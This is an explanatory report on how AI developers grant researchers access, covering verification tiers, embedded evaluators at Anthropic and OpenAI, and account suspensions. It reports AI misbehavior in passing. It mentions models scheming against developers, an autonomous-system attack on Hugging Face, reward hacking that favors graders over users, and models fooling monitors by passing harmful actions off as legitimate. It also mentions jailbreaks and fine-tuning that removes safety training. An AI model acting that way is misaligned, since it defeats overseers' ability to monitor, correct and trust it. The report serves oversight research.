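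Anthropic and OpenAI block many requests about hacking or pathogens by default, then loosen the blocks for people whose identity and work they have checked. Most applicants want to use the model as a tool, for example to find bugs in other software. The checks also affect research on the models themselves, because outsiders can't measure how much a model would help an attacker if it refuses their requests.

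OpenAI started an access pilot for cybersecurity in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI conceded that restrictions had caused friction for good-faith work. Researchers who need its more permissive models can express interest in a further, invitation-only program. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for cyber defense and sought teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. That April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the first participating organizations, which it said ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises.

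Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a more detailed system, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorized break-ins and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

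Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, however good their record is. They must show government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want Red Team Access must run background checks, use company-controlled devices and show evidence of their work. A small testing firm with no recognized accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with security certificates, and a client reference or redacted document from the past year.

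Anthropic gives these applicants more certainty than researchers seeking credits get from either company:

| Program | Who may apply | What they get | Time to a decision | What refused applicants hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or research organizations; research nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits for 12 months | Reviews every three months | An email, with no promise of reasons |
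| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers at universities and nonprofits | Up to $20,000 in credits for six months | Reviews every month | No individual reply |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Fewer blocks on defensive security work | Target of two days | An email; they can reapply after seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Fewer blocks on authorized attacks, for up to 75 people | Target of two weeks, currently longer | As for Defense Access |
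| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing of critical infrastructure, for up to 25 people | No target | As for Defense Access |

Some of the difference is justified. Checking a passport is quicker than judging a research proposal, and the cyber program is for customers on paid plans, who lose working time while they wait. Still, Anthropic emails a decision to everyone who applies for the cyber program, so not replying to rejected scientists is at least partly a choice about how to use staff time. The companies' program descriptions don't give the number of applications or the share they accept.

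If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its rules, it can narrow or withdraw an approved user's cyber access at any time, at its "sole discretion". In another version of its program page from October 2026, Anthropic listed general grounds on which it might reject an organization. These include a main business outside cyber defense, an identity it can't confirm, a legal environment in which a government might compel access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. Past criticism of Anthropic is not among the grounds, but some of them are broad, and Anthropic doesn't promise on the page to tell rejected applicants which one applied.

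In biology, OpenAI gives more weight to institutions. Applicants for trusted access need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organization, and "a biology research purpose that is consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". A university biology department can easily meet the last condition. A policy institute that wants to know whether the model would help a bioterrorist may find it harder, although the public has a strong interest in the answer.

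How applicants get access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, depends on their contract or location. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* directs organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements to one application and academic labs at US universities to another. In *Request access*, OpenAI calls the model a limited release and tells organizations it can't admit now that they may be eligible later. OpenAI has also described a special access program for "select institutions that have service agreements", whose members request an application from their account representative. This is a documented case of a relationship with the company helping applicants get access. The relationship is commercial, though, which is different from giving places to friends, and a contract gives OpenAI some recourse against a customer who misuses the model.

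None of these tiers helps the psychologist. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names verification programs for two areas, cybersecurity and the life sciences. It also prohibits content that promotes eating disorders, and forbids jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) without Anthropic's prior authorization. Even if she obtained cyber access, the safeguards in every other area would stay in place. Developers have put the most work into verifying researchers in fields where misuse could be catastrophic. That is a reasonable start, but it leaves people who study everyday harms, such as bad advice to teenagers, with fewer ways to get permission.

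### Security researchers who moved to open models

Some security researchers find the restrictions so frustrating that they have switched to models they can download. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a July article on the French technology site Begeek, reported the views of several researchers. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even inside the programs meant to relax them. He said this was pushing serious researchers toward models such as GLM, a Chinese model they can run on their own machines without anyone's approval. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker said that outside Anthropic's program, the tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

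Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said that legitimate security research is hard to distinguish from misuse because asking a model to exploit a bug can be an essential step in proving that the bug is real and worth fixing, but the same request could guide an attacker. Mark Dowd, a security researcher, objected to large private companies deciding by themselves what security work is acceptable.

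Some people prefer local models for reasons other than the restrictions. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense called the verification programs patronizing, but his team still uses the leading closed models to reverse-engineer software. It finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits with local models, and would do so even if safeguards were looser, because a sensitive flaw could otherwise leak through a cloud service or end up in training data.

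Begeek's article describes a handful of people, apparently from interviews first published elsewhere, so it can't show how common the switch is. It also predates the three tiers Anthropic introduced in October. The tiers may have helped, although Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work.

The US government imposed some of these limits. In June 2026, it restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, partly because of a report that people could bypass the models' protections. When Begeek's article appeared, Fable 5 was generally available again, but Mythos 5 was available only to approved US organizations as part of a government review.

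For research on closed models, the loss is indirect. Skilled attackers who stop using a model also stop stumbling on its weaknesses.

### Does it help to know someone at the company?

The main evidence of favoritism is still the impression Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants. They also thought that connections could affect how favorably a company responds to completed safety research. They complained of unanswered applications and unexplained rejections, though companies have no obligation to explain their decisions.

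These observations come from informal discussions among people who do the same kind of work. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, the discussions left out anyone who decided against safety research, couldn't get access to the companies they would have tested, or feared legal trouble. Some of those people may have had worse experiences, so the paper may understate the problem. On the other hand, people who help write a proposal for reform are more likely than most to have a complaint. Longpre and colleagues don't compare acceptance rates for applicants with and without connections, so they can't separate favoritism from the backlog they offer as a partial explanation.

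The complaint about unanswered applications has much better support, because it matches what applicants were told in writing. Anthropic says it receives too many applications to AI for Science to reply individually to those it doesn't approve. An undated web form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, includes the line "We will only be in touch if your application is selected for subsidy". The form doesn't include a company name, but much of its wording is the same as OpenAI's. If it is an old OpenAI form, the company has since improved, because it now promises to email every applicant.

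When a company replies to nobody it rejects, its silence toward a critic is poor evidence of hostility. But silence would also hide a rejection made because of the critic's work. Reviewers may well know about an applicant's papers that embarrass the company, since the undated application form asks which of her past research they should read.

Knowing an employee could also help an applicant without any favoritism. A friend at the company can explain which topics the reviewers care about this quarter, or confirm that an unfamiliar applicant is a real researcher, which OpenAI checks. An honest reviewer might then choose the better-connected applicant because her proposal looks stronger and safer. This would skew selection toward connected applicants just as favoritism would.

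Klyman, Longpre and colleagues argued in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that favoritism is more likely because companies generally choose the participants themselves. All six authors had worked on the 2024 paper, and their argument adds no new cases of favoritism.

Neither publication names a researcher whose application a developer refused because of her criticism. The one person Longpre and colleagues name as losing access after an embarrassing finding was an artist whose account Midjourney suspended, not a rejected applicant. But the absence of a named case is weak evidence that such refusals don't happen. Rejected applicants who get no reasons can't report them, and people who hope to apply again have little incentive to complain in public.

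Transparency scores can't show whether a developer selects researchers fairly, because a company could fully describe its admissions process and still favor researchers friendly to it. Longpre and colleagues cite the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, in which companies met on average only 25% of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. That low score shows how little outsiders could check at the time.

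### Critical findings from developers' own programs

If developers used their programs to suppress bad news, little of it would probably come out of them. The Anthropic Fellows program provides some evidence against such suppression. It gives outside engineers and researchers funding and an Anthropic mentor. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship.

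Anthropic's listed results include subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits even though the data seem unrelated to them. This was unwelcome news for AI companies, which often train models on other models' output. Anthropic also lists Petri, an open-source tool that anyone can use to look for bad behavior in models, including Anthropic's own. Some of the fellows who haven't published may have joined recently or had projects that didn't work, so the figure isn't a sign of suppression.

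The program is a limited test, though, because fellows work on what Anthropic calls some of its "highest priority" safety questions. They can report uncomfortable answers, but the company has a large say in what they study. Subliminal learning is a problem for the whole industry, so publishing research on it probably harmed Anthropic less than publishing a serious flaw found only in Claude would have.

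Researchers outside any fellowship have published findings that were more embarrassing to particular companies. Longpre and colleagues list studies in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by using languages with little training data, and others in which they removed safety training through the developers' own fine-tuning services. Several of these researchers are coauthors of the safe harbor paper. They evidently had enough access to find serious flaws and were able to publish them, although the paper doesn't say which of them, if any, had credits from a developer. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its legal protection to some academic safety research, which suggests that it doesn't simply ignore its critics.

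All of these studies were about how models behave. No amount of API credit will show whether a developer followed its own safety procedures.

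## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

To check that, an outsider has to read the company's records and talk to its staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records or staff. No developer had given outsiders deeper access before. The two companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms, so the agreements show whom a developer trusts with confidential information and what it wants in return.

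Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means secretly working against their developers. Outside evaluators had usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Tests at that stage come too late to catch a model that misbehaves while the developer is using it internally, and they can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model. They are also less reliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo's main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argued that no test of the final version could have caught it.

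### From the September pledges to the first contracts

The attack alarmed people across the field. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to embedding evaluators. The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is weaker than Altman's, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor for one narrow task.

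On September 18, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

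The same day, researchers asked in a letter for evaluators without significant commercial ties. Accenture would not meet that standard, because it both buys from Anthropic and is paid by it. It may also not meet Anthropic's own definition of independence, published a month later, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could probably survive losing Anthropic's fees, but its programmers may depend on Claude Code. A heavy user has good reason to want flaws found, but less reason to want its clients to read about them.

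On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic made the argument, and it judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Anthropic then gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of rewarding friendly reviewers.

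OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo and METR already had access to the raw reasoning text of OpenAI's models, so the company gave its deepest access partly to evaluators it knew. But Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had included unwelcome findings. One was that as reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for high-scoring behavior) continues, models can increasingly favor what their graders prefer over what users ask for.

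Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called all four good picks but had doubts about Goodfire's role. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could make another offer.

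The companies' choices also determine which subjects get this much attention. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Those priorities are sensible after the Hugging Face attack, but the psychologist won't learn from these assessments how often a chatbot helps teenagers hide eating disorders. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies child safety, but at OpenAI it will examine the company's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

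### What the agreements allow

METR's terms at Anthropic are much broader than those at OpenAI. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), describes the Anthropic terms in detail, based on the company's announcement. For OpenAI, the best sources are the evaluators' own accounts, particularly Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

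| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment team has | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
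| People and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Money and resources | Anthropic provides equipment and offices; METR may fund part of the work itself | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not on an approved list | Transluce staff work on site and have an OpenAI point of contact |
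| What the developer may redact | Information in categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can't publish | Anything Anthropic places in those categories | What employees tell them, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results about internal-only models |
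| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | The access they really had, and whether they think redactions were justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Who settles disputes | Anthropic decides what falls into a redaction category | OpenAI has a dispute procedure for its assessors | OpenAI executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

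According to Apollo, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but a finding can't be redacted just because it is unfavorable. Some news summaries have said instead that OpenAI may remove unfavorable findings. Even under Apollo's description, OpenAI could remove the confidential evidence behind an unfavorable finding, and Apollo would then have to publish the conclusion with less support.

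Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will work with at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can publish results only about released models. If it found that OpenAI's tests detect deception reliably in the released models but poorly in the internal one, its public report could include only the first result. Transluce could say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, and the board's safety committee would get the full version, but readers would not learn what the problem was.

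Anthropic keeps some information even from METR, including customer data, legally privileged communications with its lawyers, and the architecture of its models. The company says that evaluators also work with other companies, and that architectural details usually pose a big security risk and help little in assessing danger. The evaluators can see these details when relevant, if Anthropic explicitly approves. The concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR also has an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic therefore requires the six evaluators to keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

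Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. An evaluator in the lowest tier gets only the information Anthropic thinks it needs for a narrow question and can publish only with Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval. Anthropic's other partners, including Accenture, are at an early stage and have weaker rights. Anthropic wants several evaluators to reach the top tier eventually, which would be useful if only because two teams with the same access could disagree in public.

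Evaluators can learn a lot without working inside the company if it answers their questions. SecureBio, a research organization that works on biological threats, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report as a trial. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. But SecureBio had to think of the questions itself, just as the academics in Meta's election studies had to know what to ask for. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk freely to METR, which should help with this problem if staff do so.

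### METR's findings and the missing evidence

METR's published work on Anthropic already shows how these rights work in practice. On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, focusing on the risk that models might act against their developers' intentions. METR had taken on the review before the October agreement, under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or remove any passage, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR said it had changed some wording and improved its experiments after discussions with the company, but had not changed its conclusions.

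Those conclusions were critical. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 15, 2026. METR agreed, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It did not think Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. It also found that one of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could hide its actions from internal monitoring missed obvious tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents.

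METR had also read passages that Anthropic left out of the public version of the risk report, which described worrying behavior by earlier models and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the missing items. Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured, and could not have known this without METR.

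METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. NPR reported that the assessment had worried people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation of AI systems that build more powerful successors.

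METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had a right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It did so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

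Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed explanation of how it speeds up research would help its competitors, and if rapid progress is dangerous, helping them speed up could also harm the public. But outside experts can't check METR's estimate without the evidence. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might therefore have reached a more worrying conclusion or a less worrying one.

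Anthropic's right to redact also seems broader here than in its October announcement. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, whereas the announcement limits redactions to certain categories. The assessment may have had its own terms, or the categories may be broad enough to cover most of what Anthropic keeps private.

METR had an easier time in the spring, when it studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The difference in November may have come from the subject, because few things are more valuable to a rival than a way to do research faster. Greater access let METR see more of this evidence without making it public.

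Anthropic tolerated criticism in all these cases. METR published one unwelcome review in May under the older terms, another in October, when Anthropic could have stopped it, and the assessment in November. These reports are good evidence that an evaluator can embarrass Anthropic and keep its access. They provide little evidence of how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a product launch. METR is also well known enough that dropping it would attract attention, a protection that a less prominent evaluator might not have.

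### The dispute over what Apollo may examine

Apollo wanted embedded evaluators to start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to confirm or refute them. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement with OpenAI, it warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo follows the claim-based design. Apollo is to test four claims:

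1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about how much Apollo would see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He also said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

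If Meinke is right, Apollo could still find serious problems, but it could hardly confirm any of the claims. Apollo could refute the first claim by finding one stage of training that rewarded subversion, but finding no such reward in that stage would not rule it out in the others. The third claim is even harder to confirm without access beyond training, because it concerns what models did when employees used them. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims.

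The two accounts may be partly compatible. OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment, so it may have meant to start with one part of training and widen the scope later, which would fit Chen's use of "initial". But the first-stage access it announced for Apollo included selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), evaluation results and monitoring systems. One part of one model's training sounds much narrower than that, though "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion.

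Before this argument, Apollo had said that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, as did Transluce, which said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. An evaluator learns nothing about a company by refusing a weak agreement, but accepting one makes the company look more open than it may be. Apollo's right to describe its working conditions makes that false impression less likely, and Meinke's statement shows that Apollo is willing to complain publicly.

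METR's assessment at OpenAI has a narrow subject but gives METR more freedom within it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitoring may have missed. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments, which suits a search for unexpected failures better than a fixed list of questions would. But METR would miss the worst behavior if it occurred in a different run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

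### Employees who talk to evaluators

Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. She thought access to employees mattered because they could point out what evaluators had overlooked.

Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an evaluator, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

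Such rules are reasonable because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumors about other teams. Publishing such claims as fact would be unfair to the company, and asking for confirmation gives OpenAI a chance to correct errors. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for two weeks. Apollo could check this in the system's logs if it had access to them. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The less access an evaluator has to records, the more it depends on the company's cooperation to use what employees say.

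The approved list also prevents an engineer who isn't on it from raising a concern with Apollo privately. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but they wouldn't know to ask for an engineer they had never heard of. An engineer afraid of annoying her manager may also not want her name put forward.

A month earlier, on October 9, OpenAI had given its employees a reason to be cautious when it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

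The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He considered talking to METR his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared, with whom and under which rules. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a real confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, and the company might enforce the rule more strictly because the subject was embarrassing. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and concern for safety wouldn't necessarily excuse the researchers if they mishandled those secrets.

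The firings could have a chilling effect on the people embedded evaluators most need to hear from. An engineer who has read Korbak's account may decide to say as little as possible to METR or Apollo, even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason to fire him. The approved list may reassure the employees on it, who know they have permission to talk, but it may also lead everyone else to conclude that talking is risky. No published evidence yet shows how OpenAI's staff have responded.

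### Access without agreed standards

OpenAI has responded to critics by saying that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, now OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most important for assessing safety claims.

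Anthropic also said in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. But it then gave METR roughly the access of an internal risk team, so the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI chose narrower terms. OpenAI's decision to start with four organizations at once might explain it, since each one needs equipment, approvals and employees' time. OpenAI's promise to go further also has some support, because the company and Transluce have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

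Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had started, since nobody had forced it to. He pointed out that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's September pledge. He thought the agreements plausibly fulfilled the accord but fell well short of employee-level access, which seems right on the published terms. Whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is moving toward it slowly will depend largely on what it offers after the pilots.

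Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering evaluators' access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. It has already disclosed many of them, including who pays, who approves its staff and what OpenAI may redact, and it promises to report which access requests OpenAI refused.

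This kind of documentation could have alerted readers of Meta's feed experiment to the changed algorithm. It would also let readers compare Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI with METR's work at Anthropic on the same points. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in general and doesn't settle how much an embedded evaluator should see, so it is narrower than the standard that both companies say is missing. An evaluator can accurately document a bad agreement, and OpenAI could satisfy every condition Transluce has disclosed while refusing each request for more access. Transluce's report would then list the refusals but not what it might have found.

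## Terms of service and account suspensions

Apollo and Transluce negotiated with OpenAI over what they could see, but a researcher with an ordinary account accepts the developer's terms of service at sign-up without negotiating. If the developer decides that her tests broke those terms, it can close her account before she finishes the study.

### Clauses that affect research

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common ways of finding flaws, such as jailbreaking. Bans on bypassing safeguards affect testers most, because red teaming usually requires bypassing them. Anthropic still forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorization, and OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to "circumvent built-in safety filters" as grounds for a warning.

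Some researchers choose their tests from the uses that a developer's policy forbids. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a ruling on AI research discussed below, describes a study that tried jailbreak prompts in 13 scenarios taken from OpenAI's usage policy, including fraud, malware and physical harm. This design was sensible because the policy lists what OpenAI is trying to prevent, but it also meant that every successful test produced something the policy prohibited.

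Since at least 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also banned reverse engineering and the use of a model's output to build a competing model. The companies have a commercial reason for these bans, since copying a model through its answers is much cheaper than training one from scratch. But work like Carlini's, which extracted parts of a commercial model to show that it could be done, closely resembles reverse engineering. A lab that trains a small model on a chatbot's answers to study how bad behavior spreads between models might also have to argue that it isn't building a competing model.

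Developers can enforce these rules by closing accounts or suing. Longpre and colleagues objected that the terms let companies close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. They also found that companies often claimed to support independent research without saying when red teaming would be acceptable. Researchers therefore had to guess whether their work was allowed, or apply to an access program and wait for a decision.

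### From a test prompt to a closed account

OpenAI explains its enforcement process in enough detail to show what would happen to the psychologist if she tested ChatGPT without an exemption.

Suppose a researcher poses as a teenager and asks a chatbot how to hide skipped meals from her parents, and an automated system flags one in every 1,000 of these conversations. Her chance of being flagged at least once is about 1% if she has ten conversations to get one alarming transcript, but over 99% if she has 5,000 to measure how often the chatbot gives bad advice. The more rigorous study is therefore much more likely to put her account at risk. OpenAI recommends that developers check content with its moderation tool, but if she removed every prompt it flagged, she would have little left to study.

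OpenAI may then email her a warning. According to the company's help page on suspensions as of mid-November 2026, a warning means that some activity may conflict with its policies and that the user should adjust her usage, but it does not restrict the account by itself. The psychologist can comply only by changing or abandoning her study. She can also request a review through a link in the email.

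If she continues, OpenAI may suspend her account temporarily or close it permanently. OpenAI says its closure notices include the reason and the available next steps, and that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. She can appeal either decision. To review a closure, OpenAI asks for her account details, relevant information about her activity, and why she believes the decision was a mistake.

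That last question is awkward for a researcher. Unlike someone whose account was hacked, the psychologist can't say that she didn't send the prompts, and they did what the filter was supposed to prevent. Her defense is that she had a good reason, but OpenAI doesn't mention research on the page, so she can't know whether a reviewer will accept it. OpenAI gives no deadline for a decision and doesn't guarantee that a review will restore the account. In June 2026, it promised only to respond "as promptly as possible".

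Some users report that OpenAI told them less than this. In the forum thread *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user posted a closure email from that December. It said OpenAI had found activity "not permitted under our policies" but didn't name the activity or the policy. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, another user said the message had no appeal link and just told users to contact the help center. In *Account Deactivated*, a third said OpenAI had admitted its mistake on appeal and promised to restore access, but never did.

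None of the three users says they were doing AI research, and the threads give only the users' side. The posts show that the process can go wrong, but not how often, because people whose appeals succeed quickly have little reason to post on a forum. OpenAI may have improved its notices since the 2025 email.

When a company closes a researcher's account, she can lose much more than her subscription. If a lab runs several projects through one account, they all stop at once. Even if a researcher wins her appeal to OpenAI, the company may have retired the model she was using while she waited. Opening another account isn't always easy, because some companies also ban the user's email address, IP address and credit card.

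In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared what seven companies told users about enforcement:

| Company, March 2024 | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave users some justification | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least partly | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | At least partly | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
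| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

These results are out of date. OpenAI, at least, now says that it gives a reason when it closes an account. The results also record only what the researchers could find in the companies' documents, so a "No" may sometimes mean that a company had a process but hadn't published it. An appeals process alone didn't protect researchers very well, since Midjourney had one and suspended more researchers than any other company that Longpre and colleagues knew of.

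### Why developers close accounts

Developers close accounts mainly because some customers are dangerous. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers romance scams and secret influence campaigns. Another OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes malware called ScopeCreep, which could steal passwords and notify the attackers through Telegram. OpenAI detected the activity despite the attackers' attempts to hide it, banned the accounts, and worked with the website hosting the code to take it down. Waiting for proof of bad intent in such cases would give attackers more time.

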